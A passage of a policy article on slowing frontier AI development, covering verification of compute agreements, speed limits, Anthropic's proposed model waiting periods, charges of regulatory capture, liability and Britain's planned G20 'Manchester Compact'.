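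None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP recommends a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fund prototypes and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about their chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats. This work is probably the most useful thing IFP adds to the CSET options, because international proposals for pacing depend on trust that the US and China don't have. But it may take longer than the forecasts of fast progress allow.

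### Speed limits and waiting periods

GovAI lists a "speed limit" on capability growth among its options. Enforcing it requires an accurate measure of speed, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from almost none to nearly threefold, depending on how it analysed the data. A company could therefore be well under a legal limit by one method and far above it by another. A company near the limit could also stop tuning its models to the tests and appear to slow down.

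Amodei's waiting period avoids this difficulty because dates are much easier to check. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version and is delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh described in an earlier post.

The effect depends on how much the new model helps. If a company needs four months to build the next model with the new one's help and six months without it, a 90-day wait would make the job take five months instead of four. The company would do half the work with older tools during the wait, then the other half in two months with the new model. The 14-day rule would add only about five days.

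The wait would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If each model must wait 90 days before it can help build a better one, the feedback loop can repeat at most about four times a year, however capable the models become. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 repetitions, so Anthropic's version would do little to slow the loop. The 90-day wait in the proposed law would limit the fastest scenarios and be a fairly small burden in the slow ones.

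Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as helping. A company could let the new model write a training tool "for customers" and then use the tool internally. A rival outside the law's reach would not have to wait. In the four-month example, a company that loses a month with each generation would lose a three-month lead after three generations. Amodei's plan could therefore need the same international verification as the other proposals.

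### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford audits and government liaison staff more easily than newcomers, and a company in the lead gains if everyone has to slow down.

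In September Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. Product liability lets people harmed by a faulty product sue its maker. Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

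Liability works well for ordinary harm to customers but much less well for automated research, because a model that a company uses only internally may not legally be a product, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. One advantage of liability is that it doesn't require officials to judge unfinished research, which they may do badly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Karpf concludes that people like Amodei should have less power over AI, which is an argument for public regulation.

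Amodei's competitors have asked for rules too. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safety measures work before they build more capable systems. This agreement doesn't prove that the companies are sincere, but lawmakers can judge each rule by whom it burdens. A waiting period for the most capable models would mainly affect the leading companies, whereas expensive audits would burden small companies more if the law applied to them. The power to block training could do more harm than either if a government used it to favour one company or punish another.

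### Britain's plan for an agreement

Britain has so far relied on cooperation. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) noted that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. The institute said it wanted to help the industry agree on good practice rather than impose requirements.

AISI's tone was more urgent by the end of November. In a letter to the prime minister, which The Straits Times quotes, it wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In a technical primer published on 30 November, AISI warns that progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards, but adds that it could also slow down. The primer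 is mainly meant to inform, and covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of progress.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four principles are human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. These are close to the transparency options in the CSET report, but heads of government would endorse them. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

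The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, a company will probably have a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.
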